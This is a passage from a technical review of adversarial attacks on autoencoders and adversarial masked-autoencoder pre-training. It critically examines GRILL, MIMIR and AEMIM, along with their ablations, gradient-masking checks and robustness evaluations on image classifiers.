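| NVAE | Severe in many layers | Latent only | Probably 38.11% to 56.66% |

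The paper describes GRILL as "increasing output distortion from 38.11% to 56.66%" on NVAE. These figures are probably a range of gains over the strongest ordinary attack, because the DiffAE result is reported that way and the score is a distance, not a percentage. But the wording is ambiguous. Read literally, it means the distortion itself rose from 38.11% to 56.66%, a relative gain of about 49%.

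One defence moves each code towards more probable values before decoding. When the models used this defence and the attacks took it into account, GRILL's advantage reached 101.99% on NVAE, 77.59% on the $\beta$-VAE, 34.96% on the TC-VAE and 15.30% on DiffAE. GRILL had no advantage on the masked autoencoder.

GRILL's largest gains without the defence are on the two worst-conditioned models, as the explanation predicts. However, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues didn't run an ordinary output attack on these two models, because decoding took too much compute. GRILL's gains may be larger there simply because it was compared with weaker attacks.

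They also write that on these two models both the latent attack and GRILL operate "solely on the encoder" and need the same number of operations per step. If neither attack runs the decoder, the factor $\delta^*$ can't be the change in the final picture. The strongest results would then support multiplying distances inside the encoder, but they wouldn't test the objective as written.

The TC-VAE result doesn't fit the explanation well either, since GRILL improved results there without severe ill-conditioning. The researchers suggest that GRILL has benefits beyond restoring gradients.

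### Whether small singular values explain the weak attacks

The explanation fails for a purely linear autoencoder. Suppose the model stretches one input direction by 3 and another by 0.001. The gradient in the second direction is tiny, but a change there also barely moves the output. The gradient therefore leads the search towards the first direction, where a perturbation does the most harm.

A gradient that shrinks equally in every direction isn't a problem for most attacks. Sign-based steps ignore the gradient's size. Adam mostly does too, but it divides by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant, commonly $10^{-8}$, so gradients near or below that constant produce smaller steps. An easy test is to multiply the ordinary attack's loss by a million. If the attack becomes much stronger, the problem was numerical, and fixing it doesn't require a new objective.

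Small singular values can hide serious damage only if the network is nonlinear or something changes the gradient's direction as well as its size. An example with two pixels shows how nonlinearity could do this. Measured in units of the budget, each pixel's change lies between −1 and 1. Let $a$ be half the sum of the changes and $b$ half their difference. Suppose one output number changes by $a$ and another by $0.1b + 3b^3$.

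Near the clean image, the output responds ten times less to $b$ than to $a$. A sign-based search that starts there will usually move both pixels the same way and stop at $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, where the output has changed by 1. Moving the pixels in opposite directions would give $b = 1$ and change the output by 3.1. Larger changes along $b$ therefore do the most damage, even though its singular value is small at the clean image.

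GRILL can help in this case. If a hidden layer holds $a$ and $5b$, the distance measured at that layer responds strongly to $b$, and multiplying the output distance by it leads the search to the better solution. But random starts spread over the whole budget also work. With small steps, about 40% of them lead to the better solution, so at least one of five starts finds it about 92% of the time. The printed GRILL algorithm makes a single run from a point near zero. Comparing it with ordinary attacks that use several random starts across the full budget would show whether GRILL does more than random restarts alone.

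In their tests on models that answer questions about images, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also note that ordinary attacks do comparable damage at larger budgets. The weights and their singular values don't change with the budget, so they can't explain this on their own.

### What the ablation and the histograms show

To test the role of the output distance, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues removed $\delta^*$ and raised only the sum of the layer distances. The attack became weaker on both NVAE and DiffAE, so the factor is useful. Whether it helps by rescuing a lost gradient is less clear. Dividing GRILL's gradient by its loss gives

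$$\frac{\nabla L}{L} = \frac{\nabla\delta^*}{\delta^*} + \frac{\sum_k \nabla\delta_k}{\sum_k \delta_k}$$

If the output gradient $\nabla\delta^*$ were zero, only the second term would remain, and it points in the same direction as the gradient of the layer sum. Sign-based steps on a single image would then be identical with and without the factor. Adam's running averages and the different weights $\delta^*$ gives to different batches could still cause some difference, but a large gap between the two attacks suggests that $\nabla\delta^*$ was still contributing useful information.

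The ablation also removes both the output distance and the multiplication, so their effects can't be told apart. An attack that adds the output distance to the layer sum, with a tuned weight, would separate them. In another test on NVAE, GRILL was stronger when it used more of the intermediate layers. This could be because the added layers restore gradients or, more simply, because they give the search more directions to try.

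The histograms compare the sizes of the gradients during the search. Ordinary attacks produced gradients packed closely around zero, while GRILL's were larger and more widely spread. The larger size is weak evidence, because multiplying any loss by a large number widens its gradient histogram without changing the direction of any step. GRILL's histograms also had lower kurtosis, meaning that extreme values were less dominant, which rescaling can't produce. The gradient distributions therefore differed in shape, but the histograms don't show that this difference caused the extra damage. Measuring the angle between the two attacks' gradients at the same point would be more informative.

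The ordinary attacks on NVAE and DiffAE also levelled off early, at lower damage. This makes it less likely that they just needed more steps, but a search can level off at a poor local maximum even with healthy gradients, as in the two-pixel example.

GRILL is still a useful attack because it found more damaging perturbations on several models than the attacks it was compared with. This is enough to show that the results from those weaker attacks overstated the models' robustness.

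### Checks for a failed attack

The quickest check is to compare the attack with random noise of the same size. Noise drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ has only about 58% of the $\ell_2$ length of a perturbation that moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, so it is fairer to use noise that moves each pixel up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random.

The attack should change the output much more than random noise of the same size does, because most of the noise falls in directions that the code discards. If a linear autoencoder keeps 100 of 3,072 directions, random noise typically moves the output by about 18% of the noise's length, while the best perturbation moves it by 100% of its own length. An attack on such a model that moves the output only 10% more than noise does has almost certainly failed.

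Loughzali and colleagues ran this check on a medical model that answers questions about images. Random noise with the same $\ell_\infty$ budget changed 75% of the image's codes but did not make the answers less accurate. Their strongest attack left only 1% of the answers correct.

An evaluation should include random noise even if no real attacker would use it, because the noise test checks whether the gradient-based attack works. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports a defence that fails once someone fixes one line of its code. The paper includes a reply to the suggestion that the evaluation should have tried random noise. The reply, that the threat model covers only gradient-based attacks, doesn't address the purpose of the test.

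Damage should also grow with the budget, or at least not fall, because every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. If the measured damage falls, the search under the larger budget has failed, and the attacker can restart it from the perturbation found under the smaller one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that an attack on one of its classifiers didn't become steadily stronger as the budget grew. In two other classifiers, numerical rounding had turned some gradients into exact zeros.

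Any classifier should fail at a very large budget. *Keep It Real* (2025) used 400 steps and a large budget to attack classifiers that received their images through a compression autoencoder. All the models except Hyperprior failed, and the paper attributes Hyperprior's apparent robustness to gradient masking.

A similar test works for an autoencoder, even though it has no label to flip. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker could turn the image into any other image. The damage should therefore be at least the largest distance between the image's reconstruction and the reconstructions of a batch of other images. Computing these distances requires no gradients.

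More steps shouldn't reduce the damage, and an attack with many steps should do more damage than one with a single step. If it doesn't, Athalye and colleagues suspect that the longer attack is stuck in a local optimum. They also treat it as a warning sign if random sampling or a gradient-free attack succeeds where a gradient-based attack fails.

An attack that accounts for more of the model should also do at least as well as a simpler one. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a detector that shifts its input at random. An attack that averaged its gradient over ten shifts was generally stronger than ordinary PGD, but slightly weaker on one of three datasets. Reporting the detector's worse result under the two attacks for each image would avoid relying on the weaker attack to measure robustness on that dataset.

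Finally, different restarts and losses should lead to similar damage. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends repeating any attack with a random start several times on each sample, and warns that close variants of PGD are unlikely to give very different results. For an autoencoder, it would be more useful to compare an output attack, a latent attack and GRILL, using more than one distance. Their losses aren't comparable, so they all need the same final measure of damage. If one attack does much more damage than the others, its result is the one to report. Similar results are reassuring, but all the attacks may have missed the same more damaging perturbation.

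### Why MIMIR's loss plot doesn't test for masked gradients

Xu and colleagues use a plot of the loss to argue that MIMIR's robustness doesn't come from gradient masking. They start from the trained weights $\theta^*$, move them along two directions $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and plot

$$L(\theta^* + a\theta_1 + b\theta_2)$$

Because the surface is smooth, the paper concludes that the gradient is clear and easy to estimate, "which means the gradient is masked". The word "not" is probably missing, since a clear gradient is evidence against masking.

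The larger problem is that the plot varies the weights, while an attack varies the pixels. PGD needs the gradient with respect to the input, and a loss can be smooth in the weights without a useful input gradient. For example, a model might round each pixel to the nearest tenth and multiply the result by a weight $\theta$. For a fixed image, the squared error is a smooth parabola in $\theta$. But the error's gradient with respect to the pixels is zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't start, even though a small change that crosses a rounding boundary would alter the output.

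Pintor and colleagues plot the loss over the input instead, as $L(x + av_1 + bv_2)$, where $v_1$ points from the original image to the attack's final image. This plot can show that the surface the attack searches is flat or jagged, but it covers only two of the many thousands of directions open to the attacker. There is better evidence against masking in MIMIR's finished classifiers, because Xu and colleagues also tested them with AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't use gradients.

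## Using reconstruction attacks to train an encoder

Adversarial pre-training runs a reconstruction attack on each training image and then trains the autoencoder to undo the damage. Qi and Shah wrote this down for masked autoencoders in their 2022 survey, by putting the reconstruction error where adversarial training has the classification loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|Y(x+\delta) - x\|_2^2\right]$$

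The inner maximisation perturbs the visible patches to make the reconstruction worse. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model rebuilds the clean image from the perturbed one.

For example, suppose a row of pixels gets steadily brighter, with visible values 1.0 and 1.2 and a hidden value of 1.4. One model continues the trend by doubling the second value and subtracting the first, which gives exactly 1.4. Another copies the second value and is wrong by 0.2. Ordinary training selects the first model. But if an attacker can change each visible value by 0.15, the first model's error can reach 0.45, while the second's can only reach 0.35. Adversarial training therefore selects the second model, which doesn't depend on small differences between neighbouring pixels.

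Fine-tuning starts by discarding the decoder. If the decoder learned to remove the perturbation, the remaining encoder may be as fragile as before.

### MIMIR step by step

In MIMIR, the method of Xu and colleagues, one round of pre-training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images and hide 75% of the patches in each.
2. Start $\delta$ from random noise, take one PGD step of size 10/255 that raises the reconstruction error, and return $\delta$ to a budget of 8/255.
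3. Encode the perturbed visible patches and decode them into a picture.
4. Compute the squared error between this picture and the clean image, and add a penalty on the information that the code holds about the perturbed input.
5. Update the encoder and decoder to lower the total.

This stage runs for 800 epochs (passes through the dataset). Xu and colleagues then replace the decoder with a classification layer and fine-tune the whole network with ordinary adversarial training, which uses labels. They fine-tune with ten PGD steps and a budget of 8/255 on the small images of CIFAR-10, and with one to three steps and a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet.

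Their decoder has only two layers, each 128 numbers wide, while the encoder has twelve, each 192 to 768 numbers wide depending on the model. Because the decoder is so small, the encoder probably has to remove most of the perturbation.

MIMIR's forerunner, Adv-MAE, which appeared in *Poster: Boosting Adversarial Robustness by Adversarial Pre-training* (2023), also trains a masked autoencoder on perturbed inputs. After adversarial fine-tuning, accuracy under attack was higher than with non-adversarial pre-training, by 3.46 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 points on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images was also higher, by 4.94 and 1.74 points respectively.

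### The penalty on mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A code that copies its input has high mutual information with it, and a code that is the same for every image has none. MIMIR adds this quantity to the training loss, so with $z$ as the code, training lowers

$$\|Y(x+\delta) - x\|_2^2 + \lambda\, I(x+\delta,\, z)$$

The penalty pushes the encoder to discard information about its input, while the reconstruction error pushes it to keep what the decoder needs to rebuild the clean image. The perturbation doesn't help with that, so ideally the encoder discards it first.

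Mutual information is hard to compute for images, so Xu and colleagues use a substitute, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For a batch of $N$ images, one table $K_x$ records how similar each pair of perturbed images is, and another table $K_z$ does the same for their codes. The penalty is large when the two tables agree:

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{N^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_x H K_z H)$$

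Here $H$ centres the tables by subtracting averages. The weight $\lambda$ is tiny, at 0.00001.

Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical case for the penalty. Take a classifier $F$ that works well on clean images with $c$ classes, and let $p_e$ be the probability that it gives the perturbed image and its reconstruction different labels. They want $p_e$ to be large, because the perturbed image should fool $F$ and the repaired picture shouldn't. They show that

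$$I(x+\delta,\, z) \ge H(F(x+\delta)) - H_b(p_e) - p_e\log_2(c-1)$$

where $H(F(x+\delta))$ is the entropy of the predicted labels and $H_b(p_e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p_e$. If the code holds very little information, the right-hand side must be small too, which forces $p_e$ up.

The inequality is correct but constrains little here. With ten equally likely classes, the right-hand side is at most 3.32 bits, and it falls to 0.74 bits when $p_e$ is one half. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and just identifying one of them takes 15.6 bits. A code good enough to rebuild images therefore satisfies the inequality whatever $p_e$ is, and cutting its information from, say, 100 bits to 90 doesn't force $p_e$ to change.

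The argument also assumes that the perturbation makes $F$ misclassify the image. But the pre-training attack raises pixel error without using a classifier. If $F$ still labels the perturbed image correctly, a large $p_e$ means that $F$ misclassifies the reconstruction.

An upper bound in the paper, $I(x+\delta, z) \lesssim H(F(x+\delta)) - 2p_e$, requires the stronger assumption that the predicted label of the perturbed image shares as much information with the reconstruction as the whole perturbed image shares with the code. A label can share at most 3.32 bits, so the assumption fails for any code that can reconstruct a varied set of images.

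The paper's more intuitive argument holds up better. If $x$ and $\delta$ are independent, Xu and colleagues write,

$$I(x+\delta,\, z) = I(x, z) + I(\delta, z)$$

Training on reconstruction keeps $I(x,z)$ high, so lowering the total must remove information about $\delta$. The equality isn't generally true. Suppose $x$ and $\delta$ are each 0 or 1 with equal chance and the code is their sum. The code then has 1.5 bits of information about the sum, but only 0.5 about each part. If $x$ and $\delta$ are independent, though, the left side is at least as large as the right, which is enough for the conclusion. Independence is doubtful because an attack computes $\delta$ from $x$. The researchers call the assumption mild for universal perturbations, but MIMIR makes a new perturbation for every image.

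### Separating the attack from the penalty

The case for the penalty therefore rests on experiments. Xu and colleagues pre-trained ViT-T, a very small vision transformer, in four ways on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned each version for 50 epochs with ten-step adversarial training:

| Pre-training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MAE | 69.02% | 42.31% |
| One-step attack, no penalty | 74.69% | 46.28% |
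| Ten-step attack, no penalty | 73.96% | 45.77% |
| One-step attack and penalty (MIMIR) | 76.30% | 47.60% |

The one-step attack accounts for 3.97 points of the 5.29-point gain under PGD, and the penalty for the other 1.32.

The penalty's share is probably overestimated. Xu and colleagues tried two estimates of mutual information with three values of $\lambda$ each, and 47.60% is the best of the six results. Only one other setting, at 46.75%, beat the version without a penalty. The other four ranged from 43.17% to 46.19%. Random variation between runs is probably not the main problem, since three runs of a larger model on the same data gave a standard deviation of only 0.04 points.

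The researchers acknowledge that the comparison also used a learning rate poorly suited to adversarial fine-tuning. Raising it from 0.0005 to 0.1 improved the same MIMIR encoder from 47.60% to 50.40%, about twice the effect of the penalty. They don't report the four-way comparison at the better rate.

The ten-step attack did no better than the one-step attack. Extra steps also helped little in pre-training with latent attacks, where Xiang and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 81.2% with one step and 81.4% with either two or three.

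It isn't clear how much the one step contributes, because the table has no version trained on random noise of the same size. Removing noise is itself a useful training task, so some of the 3.97 points might come from having any perturbation at all.

### How much comes from pre-training itself

MIMIR's largest reported gains are over models trained without pre-training. On CIFAR-10, ViT-S, a small vision transformer that is larger than ViT-T, reached 26.17% accuracy under AutoAttack after 300 epochs of ordinary adversarial training from scratch. With MIMIR pre-training and 100 epochs of the same adversarial training, it reached 53.18%.

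Most of that gain doesn't need an adversary, since the same model reached 50.49% after plain MAE pre-training. MAE accounts for 24.3 of the 27 points, and MIMIR adds the other 2.7. MIMIR's advantage over MAE was 8.7 points for ViT-T and 2.1 for the larger ViT-B. It also fell with size in ConViT, a transformer with some of the built-in assumptions of a convolutional network, from 3.9 points for the smallest model to 1.4 for the two larger ones.

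On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues compare MIMIR with an earlier recipe that also fine-tunes a pre-trained network for 300 epochs with a two-step attack. MIMIR raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.04% to 46.10% for ViT-S and from 50.30% to 54.28% for ViT-B. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.0, it raised ViT-S from 37.52% to 49.12%. On other architectures, MIMIR roughly matched the best earlier results. A large Swin transformer reached 59.68% with MIMIR, compared with 59.56% before, and needed only 100 epochs of fine-tuning instead of 300.

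The attack reportedly adds surprisingly little to the pre-training time on ImageNet. Pre-training ViT-S took 61.2 hours with MIMIR and 59.9 with MAE, an increase of 2%, compared with 21% on Tiny ImageNet. Even a one-step attack needs an extra forward and backward pass, so one would expect a much larger increase on ImageNet. Loading the images may have taken most of the time.

### The ImageNet ablation and the collapse to 19.32%

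Xu and colleagues built up the method one change at a time for ViT-S on ImageNet. Fine-tuning lasted 100 epochs in every row except the last. APGD is AutoAttack's improved version of PGD.

| Pre-training | Attack in fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | PGD, 1 step | 66.02% | 31.40% |
| Clean images with labels | PGD, 1 step | 67.04% | 33.70% |
| Plain MAE | PGD, 1 step | 69.98% | 35.64% |
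| Attack, no penalty | PGD, 1 step | 68.24% | 19.32% |
| Attack, no penalty | PGD, 2 steps | 69.96% | 36.90% |
| MIMIR | PGD, 1 step | 71.02% | 37.22% |
| MIMIR | PGD, 2 steps | 70.78% | 38.16% |
| MIMIR | APGD, 2 steps | 68.78% | 42.86% |
| MIMIR | APGD, 2 steps, 300 epochs | 71.00% | 46.10% |

The drop to 19.32% happened in fine-tuning, not in pre-training. Xu and colleagues attribute it to catastrophic overfitting, a known failure of one-step adversarial training in which the classifier learns to resist the one-step attack but stays vulnerable to stronger ones. Two-step fine-tuning fixed the problem and raised robust accuracy to 36.90%. MIMIR didn't overfit this way under one-step fine-tuning, but one run of each version isn't enough to show that the penalty prevents it.

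With two-step fine-tuning in both cases, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 36.90% to 38.16%, or 1.26 points. The contribution of the attack is harder to isolate, because the table has no plain MAE with two-step fine-tuning. The second step raised MIMIR's accuracy by 0.94 points. If it helped plain MAE as much, MAE would have reached about 36.6%, and the attack without the penalty would have added 0.3 points. The penalty may therefore have contributed more than the attack on ImageNet, whereas the attack accounted for most of the gain on CIFAR-10.

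Both effects are much smaller than the effect of the changes to fine-tuning. Switching from PGD to APGD and tripling the number of epochs raised robust accuracy by nearly 8 points, compared with 1.58 points from replacing plain MAE with MIMIR.

### Fine-tuning on clean images leaves almost no robustness

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the pre-trained encoders on clean images alone. After 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, a ViT-S pre-trained with MIMIR classified 0.28% of images correctly under PGD, and one pre-trained with plain MAE classified 0.29%. On ImageNet the figures were 0.18% and 0.05%. After five epochs on CIFAR-10, the MIMIR model's accuracy was only 0.55%. With adversarial fine-tuning instead, it reached 56.63%.

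The MIMIR paper describes the method's robustness after clean fine-tuning as slightly better than MAE's, but it is not better on CIFAR-10 after 50 epochs, and the other differences are fractions of a percentage point. Adversarial fine-tuning is, as the paper says, a necessary part of the method. It can be short, since 5 or 10 epochs gave results similar to 100.

These figures could mean that clean fine-tuning destroyed the encoder's robustness, or that the encoder never had much. Freezing the encoder and training only a linear classifier on its codes would help to distinguish the two. Qi and Shah collected results of such tests for contrastive learning on CIFAR-10. The linear classifier had a robust accuracy of 0.63% after ordinary contrastive pre-training (SimCLR) and 40.27% after an adversarial version of it (RoCL). So label-free adversarial pre-training can produce robust codes, at least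 with a contrastive loss.

After clean fine-tuning, MIMIR did achieve higher clean accuracy on ImageNet than MAE, by 1.24 points for ViT-S and 0.28 points for ViT-B.

### AEMIM uses a latent attack instead

Xiang and colleagues designed AEMIM mainly to learn better features for ordinary images. It trains on a clean and a perturbed version of each image and gives the two reconstruction errors equal weight. The attack takes two steps and has a small perturbation budget of 2/255. The clean and perturbed images share most of the network but pass through separate normalisation layers. After this training, Xiang and colleagues discard the normalisation layers for perturbed images and fine-tune without an attack.

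The researchers' first version perturbed images to raise the reconstruction error, as MIMIR does. During training, the error on perturbed images fell far below the error on clean ones, although the attack was supposed to make the perturbed images harder to reconstruct. The researchers concluded that training favoured the added task over the original one. They attribute this to overly strong regularisation, because the attack directly targets the original task.

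The attacked images may have become easier to reconstruct because the perturbation reveals information about the hidden pixels. The attack needs their true values to raise the model's error on them. In the earlier three-value image, the model predicted 1.5 for a hidden value of 1.8, so the attack lowered the visible values. If the hidden value had been 1.2, the attack would have raised them. A model that can detect which way the visible values moved can use that direction to correct its prediction up or down. Similarly, classifiers trained on one-step attacks can learn to infer the correct class from the perturbation, which is known as label leaking.

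Xiang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but the latent attack they chose instead would remove the leak. On an MAE, it compares only the codes of visible patches, which don't depend on the hidden pixels, so the perturbation can't reveal them. A reconstruction attack that uses the clean reconstruction as its reference would also avoid the leak, because it compares two predictions without using the hidden pixels.

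MIMIR's perturbations could leak information about the hidden pixels in the same way, and MIMIR trains only on perturbed images. Giving its autoencoder perturbations computed from false values for those pixels would test this. If the reconstruction error jumped, the model had been using the perturbation to reconstruct the hidden pixels.

The final accuracies differ less than the loss curves suggest. After 300 epochs of pre-training, ViT-S reached these clean accuracies on ImageNet:

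| Attack objective in pre-training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack (plain MAE) | 80.9% |
| Reconstruction error | 81.1% |
| KL divergence between features | 81.3% |
| $\ell_2$ distance between features | 81.4% |

Even the rejected objective did slightly better than no attack. All the results fall within half a point of each other, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs, so this is only weak evidence for the latent attack.

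Each epoch of AEMIM takes 2.2 to 2.3 times as long as an epoch of MAE, so MAE should get more epochs in a fair comparison. With ViT-B, AEMIM reached 83.4% accuracy after 300 epochs, and MAE reached 83.3% after 800 epochs, which took slightly longer. A faster version of AEMIM perturbs only a quarter of the images, using a single step for each, and its epochs take about 1.3 times as long as MAE's. After 800 epochs, it reached 83.6%, the same accuracy as MAE after 1,600 epochs, in about 65% of the training time.

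The benefit was larger on unusual images, such as sketches and corrupted photographs. ViT-B's average score across four such test sets was 41.8% after 1,600 epochs of MAE, 43.4% after 800 epochs of the faster version, and 44.0% after 800 epochs of full AEMIM.

AEMIM also left some robustness to attack after clean fine-tuning, but only against tiny perturbations. With a PGD budget of about 0.5/255, a ViT-B pretrained with AEMIM classified 16.0% of images correctly, compared with 11.9% for one pretrained with MAE. Under FGSM, the AEMIM model was 1.5 points more accurate than the MAE model at a budget of 1/255, but 0.9 points less accurate at 8/255. MIMIR was tested at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, where accuracy after clean fine-tuning is close to zero for every method, so a difference like this would not have shown up.

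### Whether pixels are the wrong target

Huang and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about reconstruction as a route to robustness. They compared MAE with BEiT and PeCo, two methods that also hide patches but predict something else. A separate, already trained network assigns each patch to an entry in a fixed list of visual patterns, and the model predicts the entry instead of the pixels. All the models below are ViT-B, fine-tuned on clean ImageNet images:

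| Pre-training | What the model predicts | Clean accuracy | PGD at 0.5/255 | PGD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Class labels | 81.8% | 26.2% | 8.8% |
| BEiT | List entries | 83.2% | 25.0% | 6.9% |
| PeCo | List entries | 84.5% | 31.2% | 13.1% |
| MAE | Pixels | 83.6% | 14.3% | 1.9% |

MAE is as accurate as the others on clean images but much easier to attack. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because predicting exact pixels rewards a model for attending to fine detail, such as textures and noise, which is the kind of detail that adversarial perturbations mostly change. When they blurred images to remove fine detail, MAE lost more accuracy than the other methods. The brightening row of pixels shows how this could happen, because the more exact prediction relied on small differences.

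BEiT and PeCo differ from MAE in more than the target, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. A second experiment comes closer. Huang and colleagues kept MAE and added a perceptual distance to its pixel loss. They also tried adversarial pre-training with a four-step reconstruction attack. After clean fine-tuning, they attacked ImageNet classifiers with PGD, the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) and AutoAttack, using a budget of 1/255 for PGD and AutoAttack:

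| Pre-training | Clean accuracy | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MAE | 83.6% | 1.9% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| MAE with adversarial pre-training | 83.7% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| MAE with perceptual loss | 83.9% | 9.3% | 14.6% | 2.3% |

Under every attack, changing the target helped more than attacking the input. This supports the claim that pixel targets are part of the problem, though the perceptual loss also adds information from a second network.

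Adversarial pre-training raised accuracy under PGD by 6.5 points, but AutoAttack still fooled the classifier on essentially every image. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gains were weak under AutoAttack and C&W because these attacks generate perturbations differently from PGD. But robustness depends on whether any perturbation within the budget succeeds, however it is generated.

The researchers were surprised that clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD rose together, since adversarial training usually raises accuracy under attack but lowers clean accuracy. The gain in clean accuracy was only 0.1 points, and it didn't recur on two smaller datasets. On photographs of birds, adversarial pre-training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.2% to 5.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.8% to 78.0%. On images of textures, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 5.2% to 9.1% and clean accuracy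 fell by two points.

Qi and Shah list another discouraging result for clean accuracy. A ViT-B pre-trained as a masked autoencoder on FGSM perturbations for 400 epochs reached 83.09% on ImageNet, compared with 83.51% without the perturbations. AEMIM's version with the reconstruction objective gained 0.2 points over MAE, but it also trained on clean images and used separate normalisation layers for clean and perturbed images.

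### Different aims and the lack of replications

These studies look contradictory partly because they measure different things. Xu and colleagues want a good starting point for adversarial fine-tuning, so they use large perturbations and test the robust classifier at the end. Losing some detail in the code does them little harm, since adversarial fine-tuning would probably discard fragile features anyway. Xiang and colleagues want features that work well on ordinary and unusual images without adversarial fine-tuning. To keep the perturbation from dominating training, they include clean images and use a quarter of MIMIR's perturbation budget. Huang and colleagues want robustness without adversarial fine-tuning, and they use adversarial pre-training only as a baseline for their own defence, which alters each image at test time.

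So AEMIM's result doesn't show that MIMIR uses the wrong attack. Nobody has compared the two objectives under MIMIR's conditions, using the same encoder, perturbation budget and adversarial fine-tuning, and evaluating with AutoAttack. Including random noise in that comparison would also show whether the perturbation has to be adversarial.

Later work has built on the general approach without repeating these ablations. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer via Masked Adaptive Ensemble* (2024) pre-trains two encoders in the style of MAE, one on clean images and one on adversarial versions of them. It hides the same patches in both versions of an image and adds a contrastive loss to the reconstruction loss. Because the method uses two encoders and an extra loss, its accuracy can't confirm how much MIMIR's attack or penalty contributes. An independent test would have to vary the attack and the penalty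 separately.

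## Judging an encoder with label-free and label-guided attacks

Researchers usually measure a classifier's robustness with a label-guided attack, which raises its loss on the correct label. They can also test the encoder without labels, using a latent or reconstruction attack. The results of the two kinds of test can differ by more than 20 percentage points on the same model.

### Three attacks on MIMIR's fine-tuned models

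After adversarial fine-tuning, Xu and colleagues tested their MIMIR classifiers against an attacker who knows how the defence works. They designed two attacks for this. PGD-MI adds the mutual-information penalty from pre-training to the classification loss $L_{CE}$, and raises

$$L_{CE}(x+\delta,\, y) + \lambda\, I(x+\delta,\, z)$$

PGD-fea doesn't use the label. It raises the distance between the clean and perturbed features, $\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2$, which makes it a latent attack. Both attacks ran for 100 steps, while the ordinary PGD beside them in the comparison ran for 20. With a budget of 8/255, the accuracies were:

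| Dataset | Model | Clean | PGD | PGD-MI | PGD-fea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-S | 88.11% | 56.63% | 56.31% | 78.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B | 89.30% | 58.14% | 57.85% | 80.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | ConViT-S | 87.49% | 56.35% | 56.16% | 78.52% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ViT-S | 63.33% | 26.37% | 26.18% | 57.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ViT-B | 65.06% | 25.41% | 25.05% | 58.90% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ConViT-S | 62.29% | 26.39% | 26.29% | 58.50% |

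Almost all of PGD-MI's slight advantage over PGD comes from its extra steps. Ordinary PGD with 100 steps leaves ViT-S at 56.34% on CIFAR-10, so the mutual-information term accounts for 0.03 points, or three of the 10,000 test images. On Tiny ImageNet, 100-step PGD is 0.01 points stronger than PGD-MI. The term's weight is so small that it rarely changes the direction of a step. A larger weight might not help, because a code can hold a lot of information about its input and still lead to the right label.

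PGD-fea is much weaker than PGD, even with five times as many steps. It lowers ViT-S's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9.7 points, while 100-step PGD lowers it by 31.8. On Tiny ImageNet, the drops are 6.0 and 37.2 points.

Xu and colleagues report no reconstruction attack on the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so the decoder from pre-training would no longer match it. To run such an attack, one could freeze the fine-tuned encoder and train a new decoder on its codes.

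### The budget behind the ImageNet figures

The same test on ImageNet gave accuracies of 54.56% for ViT-S and 55.41% for ViT-B under PGD, with a stated budget of 4/255. These figures don't fit the paper's other results. An earlier version of the paper reports that, under 20-step PGD, ViT-S has an accuracy of 40.98% at 4/255 and 54.56% at 2/255, while ViT-B has 41.26% and 55.42%.

The clean accuracies also suggest that the budget was 2/255. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each budget. The 4/255 models classified 71.29% (ViT-S) and 73.22% (ViT-B) of clean images correctly, while the tested models scored 72.27% and 73.51% under PGD-fea. If the tested models were the 4/255 models, the attack would have raised the accuracy of both.

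If the budget was 2/255, PGD-fea lowered each model's accuracy by about 2.3 points, and 100-step PGD lowered it by about 20. The ConViT-S figures fit neither budget, so readers would have to check the released code for the budget used on that model.

### Stable features or a badly aimed attack

Xu and colleagues used PGD-fea to evaluate the features, and they conclude that MIMIR withstands both attacks. However, the classification layer receives only the features, so PGD can change a label only by changing them. It did this for about 32% of the CIFAR-10 test images, within the same budget. At least 22% of the images are classified correctly under PGD-fea but misclassified under 100-step PGD. For each of these images, a small perturbation that changes the features harmfully exists, but PGD-fea failed to find one. The accuracy of 78.41% under PGD-fea therefore makes the features seem more stable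 than they are.

A small example shows how a latent attack can miss. Take the earlier encoder that multiplies the first input number by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose a classifier uses only the second code number and changes its label if that number falls by more than 0.3. The attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.4:

| Attack | Best perturbation | Code moves by | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
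| Latent | Change the first number by 0.4 | 1.2 | Unchanged |
| Label-guided | Lower the second number by 0.4 | 0.4 | Flips |

The latent attack moves the code three times as far and has no effect on the label.

An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4 changes the outcome because it lets the attacker move both input numbers by the full 0.4. The latent attack does this, but raising the second number increases the distance between codes just as much as lowering it. The label flips only if the random start leads the attack to lower the second number, which the label-guided attack always does.

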